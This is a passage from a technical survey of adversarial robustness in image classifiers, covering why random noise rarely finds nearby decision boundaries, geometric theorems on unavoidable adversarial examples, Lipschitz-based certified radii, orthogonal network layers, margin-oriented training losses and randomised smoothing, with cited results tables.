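Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can move an input across it, and for an input with n values, that part is typically about 1/√n of the noise's length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise up to ten times as long as the distance to the boundary moves the image across it less than once in ten million attempts.

An accurate classifier can have typical inputs this close to its boundary. Sutton and colleagues show how with two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, with centres 0.05 on either side of a flat boundary. Along any one direction, a random point is usually within about 0.01 of its class's centre. The boundary therefore puts fewer than two points in a million on the wrong side, even though nearly every point is less than 0.1 away from it. Random noise of length up to 0.1 leads to a wrong decision for fewer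 than one point in 30,000.

This effect depends on the gap between the centres and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also consider two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. The typical distance to the boundary is then of order 1/√n. The part of the noise that points towards the boundary is of the same order, so random noise still pushes inputs across it however many dimensions there are. When the noise ball is as large as the half-balls, about a quarter of decisions change. Random tests therefore miss the boundary because of a small safe radius around typical inputs, even though that radius might seem reassuring.

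They checked this on trained image classifiers. For each image that a gradient-based attack could fool, they measured the length of the smallest successful change they had found. They then tried 2,000 random changes up to five or ten times as long and counted the image if any of these changes altered the decision. The first three rows of the table give medians over many two-class problems, and the last two are for standard 1,000-class networks. All five rows use images that the networks had not trained on.

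| Data | Values per image | Images fooled by the attack | Of these, changed by noise up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | 1.4% |

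The table confirms that noise is a far weaker test than an attack, especially for large images, but it does not confirm the formula. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, 2,000 noise attempts at ten times that distance should succeed for at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but they succeeded for 40.6%. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single gradient direction, so the boundary may be closer than the measured distance. If it were half as far away, each attempt would have about a 0.3% chance of success, and about six of the 2,000 would be expected to succeed. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

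Adding noise during training did not solve the problem. When Sutton and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, even large noise did little to protect the networks from attack, and it greatly reduced their accuracy. They also argue that defences which test an input with random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with its dimension. (Randomised smoothing, which a later section covers, uses noise differently. It replaces the classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies and gives guarantees about that vote.)

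### How close is the boundary in trained networks?

Early explanations of adversarial examples focused on steepness. As Brau and colleagues recount, Szegedy and colleagues treated a network as a chain of layers, calculated an upper limit on how much each layer could amplify a change, and found that these limits were large. It therefore seemed plausible that two nearly identical images could get very different scores. But multiplying the limits together to bound the whole network's steepness can greatly overstate it. The linear example also shows that an input can be very close to the decision boundary even when the score is not especially steep.

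Brau and colleagues took a more direct measurement, following the score of a standard network, ResNet-56, from one CIFAR-10 image to the decision boundary. Although the network gave the correct class a margin of 10.2, they reached the boundary after moving a distance of only about 0.07 in the direction in which the margin fell fastest. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, would alter each value by about a third of a 1/255 step.

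The margin fell by an average of nearly 150 per unit of distance, so this network is steep near that image. The input's high dimension also matters, because if the margin were linear in this region, random noise of length 0.07 would typically change it by only about 0.2.

Brau and colleagues plotted a second network for the same image, one whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1. Its decision is provably unchanged within a distance of about 0.24, although by their formula its margin must be only about 0.34. The first network, whose margin was thirty times as large, was therefore much easier to fool. A single image can't show how far away the boundary usually is, but it is enough to show that one can't judge robustness from the margin alone.

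### Can geometry make nearby errors unavoidable?

According to some theorems, errors must lie close to typical inputs, whatever kind of classifier one uses. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem in 500 dimensions, where points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 and points of the other lie on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3.

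"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. But a search that moved points along the inner sphere, which keeps the true class the same, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

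"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10. Doubling the bound requires an error rate below two in a million.

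The proof uses the fact that errors covering a given area of a sphere are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around a single pole. In high dimensions, almost all of the sphere's area is close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly to the equator, where most points are. Gilmer and colleagues tested 60 networks of three designs and found that their errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

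The limit disappears if the classifier makes no errors at all, which is possible here because the two spheres are perfectly separable, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, which computes a weighted sum of squares, and it reached an error-free solution when given unlimited training data. With only a million training points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its 500 weights were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. The wrong weights average out on a typical point, which spreads its length over all 500 axes, but an attacker can choose a point that lies mostly along the axes with the worst weights.

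Gilmer and colleagues also looked for such a limit on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but was at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So geometry alone doesn't force this network's errors to be that close, and they could be farther away without being fewer.

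### A theorem for any classifier

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a result that doesn't depend on the error rate. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and a classifier assigns class c to at most half of the sphere. A point is safe if the classifier correctly labels it c and gives the same label to every point within distance ε of it, measured along the surface.

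1. The region with other labels covers at least half the sphere.
2. Expanding this region by ε covers at least as much of the sphere as expanding a hemisphere by ε would.
3. In high dimensions, an expanded hemisphere covers nearly everything. The share it misses is at most 0.63·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
4. All safe points are in the missed part. If class c is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread over the sphere, the probability that a random member of the class is safe is at most V times that share.

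The proof doesn't use the score, so it works for a lookup table, a network full of hard thresholds or a very smooth network, as long as the regions have well-defined areas. Continuity therefore doesn't cause these nearby boundaries, and adding or removing it won't get rid of them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites similar theorems by Fawzi and colleagues and by Mahloujifar and colleagues for any division of a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable parts.

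For example, suppose two classes fill opposite halves of a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, so that V = 2. With ε = 0.1, less than 1% of the class is safe, even for a perfect classifier that divides the sphere along the equator. Nearly every point has a neighbour within 0.1 in the other hemisphere, but that neighbour belongs to the other class, so the change in decision is correct. The neighbour still counts as an adversarial example because the theorem's definition refers only to the original point's true class, not the neighbour's.

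For images, Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result on the cube of all possible pixel values. The probability that a random image of the class is safe is at most U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε²), where U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the cube and ε is a straight-line distance. With ε = 10, this bound is tiny even when U is 10²⁷⁰. But densities in high dimensions can be much larger. A class spread evenly over all images whose 150,528 pixel values lie between 0.005 and 0.995 would have a density of about 10⁶⁵⁷, and the bound would no longer guarantee anything.

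That doesn't make the class safe, because these images fill a slightly smaller cube, and applying the theorem to that cube gives almost the same guarantee that a boundary is nearby. A high density matters only if it reflects real structure in the data. The theorem is also weak for the commonly studied attacks that limit the change to each pixel value separately.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels multiplies all distances by b but otherwise leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged. More dimensions are therefore not harmful in themselves. They also found that networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to attack than networks for enlarged MNIST digits with a similar number of pixel values, and they suggest that this is partly because CIFAR-10 images are more varied. The experiment compares particular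 trained networks, so it can't show how much of the gap is unavoidable for any classifier.

### Concentrated data can escape

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) observe in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that people recognise images despite small changes, so at least one fairly robust classifier for natural images exists. They show that if a classifier is robust to changes of length ε, nearly all of at least one class must lie in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε).

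An input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside its region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Shrinking the radius of a ball from 1 to 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume. For a classifier to be robust on a class, most of the class's members must lie in a similarly tiny fraction of the region's volume.

Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition, which requires each class to have its own region, with few of its members within 2ε of another class's region. A robust classifier then exists. Roughly, it gives each class's label to every input within ε of that class's region.

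Shafahi and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the following example on the sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its members' distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Its density is therefore infinite at P, which makes the theorem's density term V infinite, so the bound gives no information. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut along the edge of the first class separates the two perfectly. If inputs can be moved by at most ε = 0.01, only the outer tenth of the first class is vulnerable, along with almost none of the second if the dimension is high. If the classes are equally common, about 95% of all inputs are then safe.

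Pal and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that the data are sufficiently spread out. Their own theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for finding one. Their argument from human vision is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how concentrated photographs are or how large a change the best possible classifier could tolerate. (A later section covers whether training finds such classifiers.)

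### A stable decision can be wrong

The theorems above use different definitions of robustness. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) distinguishes work that requires the output to stay the same under small input changes from work that requires it to be correct at every nearby input. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when x ≥ 0, and an input moves from −0.02 to 0.03. A classifier with its boundary at 0 changes its decision and is right both times. One with its boundary at 0.1 answers "no" both times, so its decision is stable but wrong for the second input.

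The open-ball argument concerns only stability, so it also applies to inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For those inputs, it guarantees that small enough changes leave the wrong decision in place. Brau and colleagues point out that certified radii have the same limitation, since proving correctness would require knowing the true class when the classifier is in use. Researchers therefore usually report the share of labelled test inputs that are both classified correctly and stable within a stated radius.

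A poor classifier can score well even on this measure. Pal and colleagues give the example of data that are 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always predicts "dog" scores 95% at every radius but never recognises a cat.

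## How does a bound on the score's steepness give a guaranteed radius?

If the score has Lipschitz constant L and the input moves a distance d, the score changes by at most L·d. To switch a yes-or-no decision, the score has to get from s(x) to the threshold t, so it has to change by at least the margin, |s(x) − t|. The decision therefore stays the same at every input closer to x than

|s(x) − t| / L.

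This distance is a certified radius. The proof doesn't depend on how an attacker chooses the change, so a better attack can't invalidate it. If L is known, calculating the radius takes a single run of the network. An upper bound on L also works, although a larger bound gives a smaller radius. An underestimate of L gives no guarantee, because the resulting radius can be too large.

### One input, three radii

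In the running example, s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), the input x = 0.01 is 0.01 from the decision boundary for every k. We can certify the decision at this input using either the score s with a threshold of 0.5 or the score kx with a threshold of 0, since both give the same decisions.

| | k = 1 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True distance to the boundary | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Margin of s | 0.0025 | 0.49995 |
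| Lipschitz constant of s | 0.25 | 250 |
| Certified radius from s | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Margin of kx | 0.01 | 10 |
| Lipschitz constant of kx | 1 | 1,000 |
| Certified radius from kx | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With k = 1,000, the logistic score certifies a fifth of the true distance for an input at x = 0.01. Its Lipschitz constant of 250 is its slope at the boundary, but the curve flattens to a slope of about 0.05 by x = 0.01. Its margin also can't exceed 0.5, so even an input at x = 5 gets a radius of only 0.002. The score kx has the same slope everywhere, so its certificate is exact. Certificates for networks therefore normally use the scores before the logistic function or softmax.

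Neither a large margin nor a small L alone guarantees a large radius. Going from k = 1 to k = 1,000 makes the logistic margin 200 times as large but cuts the certified radius to a fifth. For kx, the same change makes L 1,000 times as large but leaves the radius unchanged. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing all of a network's scores by a constant divides the margin and L equally, so every certified radius stays the same. For example, dividing a network's scores by 500 can reduce L from 500 to 1 without making any input safer.

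### Where the square root of 2 comes from

With several classes, L usually applies to the whole list of scores, so moving the input a distance d moves the list a Euclidean distance of at most L·d. Suppose the scores are 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.3. The smallest change to the scores that removes the lead lowers the first by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15. Its length is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.212, which is 0.3/√2.

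The general proof has three steps.

1. The top class's lead over class j is the dot product of the score list with a vector that has 1 in the top class's position, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.
2. This vector has length √2, so the lead can change by at most √2 times the distance that the score list moves, which is at most √2·L·d.
3. The smallest lead is the margin M over the runner-up, so no class can overtake the top one while d is below M/(√2·L).

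The guaranteed radius depends on what L measures. If we know only that each score has Lipschitz constant L, the top score could fall by L·d while another rises by L·d, so the radius is M/(2L). If L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead, the radius is M/L, as in the two-class case.

The certified radius also depends on how we measure distance. The p-norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the radius as 2^((1−p)/p)·M/L when this norm is used for both inputs and scores. For L = 1 and the three scores above, the radius is 0.3 for p = 1 (the sum of the absolute changes), 0.212 for p = 2 (Euclidean distance) and 0.15 for p = ∞ (the largest single change).

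Changing the norm also changes L, often by much more than this factor. The linear score from the previous section, with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of about 3.9. If distance is instead the largest change to any one pixel value, the constant is the sum of the absolute weights, about 1,505. For an image with a margin of 1, the certified radii are 0.26 and 0.00066. Both are exact, and the same attack reaches both, because changing every value by 0.00066 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.26.

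Massena and colleagues extend the certificate to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. The attacker has one budget, a limit on the total change to the image. Under Euclidean distance, switching the labels of a set of pixels takes a change of at least the square root of the sum of their squared radii. Suppose four pixels have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.5. The attacker might be able to switch any one of them, but not all four, because the squared radii sum to 0.30 and the squared budget is only 0.25. Adding pixels in order from the smallest radius until the budget is reached gives the largest number that could switch, here three. They compute such certificates in less than 0.1 seconds on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They call the bound pessimistic, since the attacker may not be able to find an input that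 changes the scores in the required way.

### Why the bound on L is usually loose

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, but it is exact only if every layer can stretch the same input change by its maximum factor. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, doubles the first and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Over many layers, such mismatches can make the bound far too large.

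*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites Virmaux and Scaman's result that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off, and the network is linear for each pattern of on and off units. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among all the patterns that can occur, and with 300 hidden units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns to consider.

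Even the exact constant can give a poor certificate, because the steepest slope may occur far from the input. The toy spam filter from the first section computes z = h₁ − 3h₂ − 1.9, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). It classifies an input as spam when z is at least 0. Its two layers have constants √2 and √10, and their product, about 4.47, happens to be exact. At (1, 2), where z = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.1/4.47, or about 0.022.

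A local bound on L, which covers only inputs near x, can give a larger radius. Within 0.5 of (1, 2), x₁ is less than x₂, so h₂ is 0. The steep slope occurs only where h₂ is nonzero, so in this region z is x₁ + x₂ − 2.9, with slope √2. Dividing the margin by this local constant gives 0.071, which is the true distance to the boundary and more than three times the global certificate. In general, if L is valid within a distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and the margin divided by L.

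Local bounds need a new calculation for every input, and they tend to loosen as r grows because more hidden units can switch. Verification programs try to prove directly that the decision can't change within a given distance. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that doing this completely for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so recent programs usually solve a relaxed problem and sometimes return "unknown". Massena and colleagues note that even in the leading verification competitions, the only networks that label every pixel of an image are simple ones with fewer than a million parameters.

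Slopes between sampled inputs are easy to measure, but they can never exceed L, so the largest one gives only a lower bound on L, and a certificate needs an upper bound. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the proven bounds for ordinary pre-trained networks vacuous and warn that a local estimate can be too low and silently break the guarantee.

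A better bound can't help if the boundary is close to the input, as it was for the ResNet-56 image in the previous section. Researchers therefore usually build the network so that they know L in advance, then train it to have large margins.

### Building a network with a known constant

Most designs give every layer a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. The simplest method divides each matrix by its largest singular value, which is its Lipschitz constant, but this leaves the other singular values below 1, and changes in those directions shrink at every layer. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve lengths. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so |Wx|² = xᵀWᵀWx = |x|². A product of such layers can't have the mismatches that make the usual bound loose.

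The ReLU activation function has Lipschitz constant 1, but it erases any change from one negative number to another. Lipschitz networks therefore often use the absolute value or MaxMin, which sorts numbers in pairs.

Brau and colleagues divide the methods for keeping matrices orthogonal, or at least keeping their constants at 1, into three groups.

The first method adds a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity. With suitable settings, one gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. In training, however, the classification loss also changes the weights, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.02, the product is about 1.9, which almost halves the certified radius. Anyone using this method has to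 bound the layers' constants after training instead of assuming they are 1.

The second method, parameterisation, trains free numbers and converts them into an orthogonal matrix by a formula. Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V is any matrix with independent columns. For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends the input (3, 1) to (1, −3), and both have length √10.

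W is orthogonal for every such V. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ keeps the part of an input that lies along the columns of V and removes the rest. Applying P twice has the same effect as applying it once, so PP = P. Since W = I − 2P is symmetric, WᵀW = (I − 2P)(I − 2P) = I − 4P + 4PP = I. W is a reflection that reverses the part of the input along the columns of V and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent can change V freely, and W stays orthogonal. For convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, BRONet uses the formula separately at each frequency after a Fourier transform.

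One such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, since it only reflects, but Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of these layers competed well with other designs. They also argue for using an exact formula instead of the approximations in two earlier designs, SOC and LOT. SOC approximates an orthogonal matrix with a series, and stopping the series too early can leave a layer with a constant above 1. LOT uses repeated corrections, which Lai and colleagues observed could lose orthogonality during training, even in 64-bit arithmetic. In either case, the certificate still divides by an L of 1, so the certified radius would be too large.

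The third method starts with an orthogonal W and changes the optimiser so that every step keeps W orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step adds a correction to each entry of W, which almost always destroys orthogonality. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then multiplies W by a small rotation in the remaining direction.

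An exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. When the step is small, Hu and colleagues replace exp(A) with I + A + A²/2. For a 2-by-2 rotation at the largest step where they use this formula, the approximation stretches lengths by about two parts in ten million. Because these errors accumulate over thousands of steps, Hu and colleagues replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data.

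This method works for matrices but not directly for convolution filters, and Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly for filters. LipNeXt avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter applied to one channel, wrapping around at the image's edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the channel and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

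### Training for margin

An input counts towards certified robust accuracy at radius ε only if the network classifies it correctly with a margin above √2·L·ε. So even a network with L = 1 can have tiny certified radii if it was trained without regard to its margins. Brau and colleagues describe such a network's certificates as correct but close to zero.

Ordinary cross-entropy does not depend on ε, but the value of L affects how far training moves the boundary from the inputs. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives a loss of only 0.007, so training does little to increase it further. That margin certifies a radius of 3.5 if L is 1, but only 0.028 if L is 128. Rescaling the scores after training doesn't change any radius, but fixing a different L before training does, because it changes how far inputs have to be from the boundary before the loss is small.

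Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of L. For each network, they measured the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, the share they could certify at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and the share it still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a radius of 0.5.

| L | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
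|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

In the last row, almost no images have a certified radius of 0.14, but nearly a third stay correct when attacked at more than three times that distance. Although the attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, a gap this large suggests that the bound is very loose for this network.

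LiST, Chiron and colleagues' method, chooses L during training. After each pass through the data, it checks the network's predicted probabilities on held-out images, then lowers L if they are too confident and raises it if they are not confident enough. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other, around 35 on CIFAR-10. The resulting network classifies 86.6% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 34.5% at a radius of 0.14, although another of their tables gives only 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. A value of L that makes the probabilities accurate therefore isn't the one that certifies the most images.

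Other losses target the margin directly. A hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − M), penalises an input until its certified radius reaches ε. Another loss subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, so the correct class needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. With an offset of 3, LiST's accuracy falls to 76.9%, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.14 rises to 63.1%.

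GloRo, a method that Brau and colleagues describe, adds an extra class that means "no answer". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, so it is the highest score exactly when the margin is too small to certify the radius ε. For L = 1 and the scores 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2, the extra class scores 4.08 if ε is 0.2, so the network gives its usual answer. If ε is 0.25, the extra class scores 4.15 and the network gives no answer. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the scores, including the extra one, so an input has a low loss only if its correct class also outscores "no answer". Any two inputs that get different real answers are at least 2ε apart.

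Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule to detect attacks. If a change of length at most ε switches the decision, the altered input's margin is at most √2·L·ε, because otherwise its certified radius would include the original input. Rejecting every input with a margin up to that limit therefore catches every successful attack within ε.

The guarantee holds if L is a valid bound, but for ordinary networks Zhang and colleagues use a local estimate. On a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every attack they tested, but the estimate was high enough for a formal guarantee in only 62–82% of cases. The detectors can also reject many harmless inputs. At ε = 0.5, one rejected 93.6% of unaltered images on a normally trained VGG16, and 32.2% after training that increased the margins.

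Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small L can't have large margins everywhere, so training should use its limited capacity on inputs where a larger margin helps. An earlier loss subtracts a multiple of the margin from cross-entropy when the decision is correct, and it rewards extra margin at the same rate no matter how large the margin is. Their replacement, the logit annealing loss, reduces this reward as the margin grows, which leaves more capacity for inputs that don't yet have a useful radius.

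### How much can current networks certify?

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified robust accuracy for Euclidean radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 108/255 (about 0.42). The figures for BRONet and LipNeXt come from Hu and colleagues. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, and M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Data | Network | Unaltered | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
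|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | LipNeXt, 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
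| ImageNet | BRONet, 86M | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported |
| ImageNet and generated images | BRONet, 86M | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

These radii are small. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about two thirds of a 1/255 step, which is too little to see. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, and the version trained for that radius classifies 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. For an earlier network, LiResNet, Hu and colleagues report 14.2% certified and 18.8% classified correctly.

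LipNeXt and BRONet perform similarly at similar sizes. On CIFAR-10, the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt is within a point of BRONet both on unaltered images and at the smaller radius, though it does better at the larger one. On ImageNet, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy with less than a twentieth of the parameters, if it can also train on generated images. LipNeXt's main advantage so far is that Hu and colleagues could make it much larger without training becoming slow or unstable. (The price of robustness in parameters and data is the subject of a later section.)

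The best network also depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger LipNeXt certifies more images than the smaller one at a radius of 0.14 but fewer at 0.42. An older design, AOL, certifies 49.0% at 0.42, more than either LipNeXt, but classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

### Certified and measured robustness

Adversarial training is the main alternative. For each training example, it searches for the small change that increases the loss most, then trains the network on the altered example. The search may miss the worst change, so adversarial training gives no guarantee. Researchers can only attack the finished network and report how often it stays correct, and a stronger attack may later lower that figure.

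At any radius, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, because a certificate can miss images that are safe, and an attack can fail to find a perturbation that changes the classification even when one exists.

Chiron and colleagues attacked both kinds of network with AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which allows a fairly direct comparison. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 87.0% of unaltered images correctly and 61.9% under attack. LiST without an offset classified 86.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 43.3% under attack. An offset of 3 raised its accuracy under attack to 53.0% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points. In this experiment, the networks with a limit on L were less robust to known attacks than the adversarially trained one, but the limit allows a proof for individual images,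 which adversarial training doesn't provide.

The larger LipNeXt networks may have reduced this difference. With generated images, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.42, not far below the 61.9% that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified correctly under attack at 0.5. But LipNeXt is much larger and had more training data, and the radii differ. Adversarial training has also improved with more data. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 stays correct on 74% of images under attack, after training on 300 million generated images. They don't give the size or type of change made to the images, so this figure can't be compared directly with the certified ones.

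Adding noise to the input can also produce certificates, as the next section explains. This works with any network, but Zhang and colleagues note that each decision requires running the network hundreds or thousands of times, while a Lipschitz certificate requires one run.

### Transformers

Researchers have made much less progress on Lipschitz certificates for transformers than for convolutional networks. Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius is zero.

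Several designs replace the parts that make the score's steepness hard to bound. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance. The resulting layer is Lipschitz, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer compares token vectors by the angle between them, so their lengths don't affect the comparison. It also replaces layer normalisation with mean subtraction and gives its skip connections adjustable weights.

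Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They say these designs are more useful for keeping training stable. LipNeXt borrows some of the overall structure of recent transformers, but it has no attention layers, so its results don't show that attention can be certified.

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack detector on an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16. At a radius of 0.1, it rejected all the successful attacks in the test and 3.6% of unaltered images. The detector relies on a local estimate of L, so rejecting all of these attacks doesn't guarantee that it would catch every other attack within the same radius.

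## Can a discontinuous classifier be robust?

A classifier whose score jumps can be as robust as one whose score is smooth, because robustness depends only on the decisions, not on the shape of the score around the decision boundary. A step function that outputs 1 if x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise makes the same decisions as the running example, 1/(1 + exp(−kx)) with threshold 1/2, so both have their boundary at 0. If every input that occurs in practice is at least 1 away from 0, no change smaller than 1 can alter either classifier's decision.

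The step function lacks a certificate. It outputs 1 at both x = 0.01 and x = 5, so its output doesn't indicate how far away the jump is, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant by which to divide the margin. Brau and colleagues stress that a classifier can be robust even when we have no way to prove it. We know where the jump is in this example, but nobody can inspect the whole boundary of a network with thousands of input values. Randomised smoothing can certify a radius from decisions alone, whether or not the score is continuous, but the certificate applies to a smoothed version of the classifier instead of the original.

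### From a step to a distance

Randomised smoothing replaces the decision of any classifier, called the base classifier, with a majority vote of its decisions on copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. Here the base classifier is the bare step, and the noise has standard deviation σ.

1. The base classifier answers "yes" to a noisy copy of x if x plus the noise is at least 0.
2. This happens with probability Φ(x/σ), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a. As a function of x, this probability is a smooth curve.
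3. The majority is "yes" when the probability is at least 1/2, which is when x ≥ 0. Smoothing has not moved the boundary.
4. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns the probability back into x/σ. Multiplying by σ gives x, which for a positive input is its exact distance from the boundary.

For example, with σ = 0.5 and x = 0.3, about 72.6% of the votes are "yes". Φ⁻¹(0.726) is 0.6, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

An ordinary Lipschitz certificate, which divides the probability's margin by its steepest slope, would also work but give a smaller radius. The slope is at most about 0.4/σ, or 0.8 here, so the margin of 0.226 gives a radius of 0.283. A radius computed this way can't exceed about 1.25σ, because the margin can't exceed 1/2. Using Φ⁻¹ removes this limit, much as using the score before the logistic function did in the running example.

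### Why it works for any base classifier

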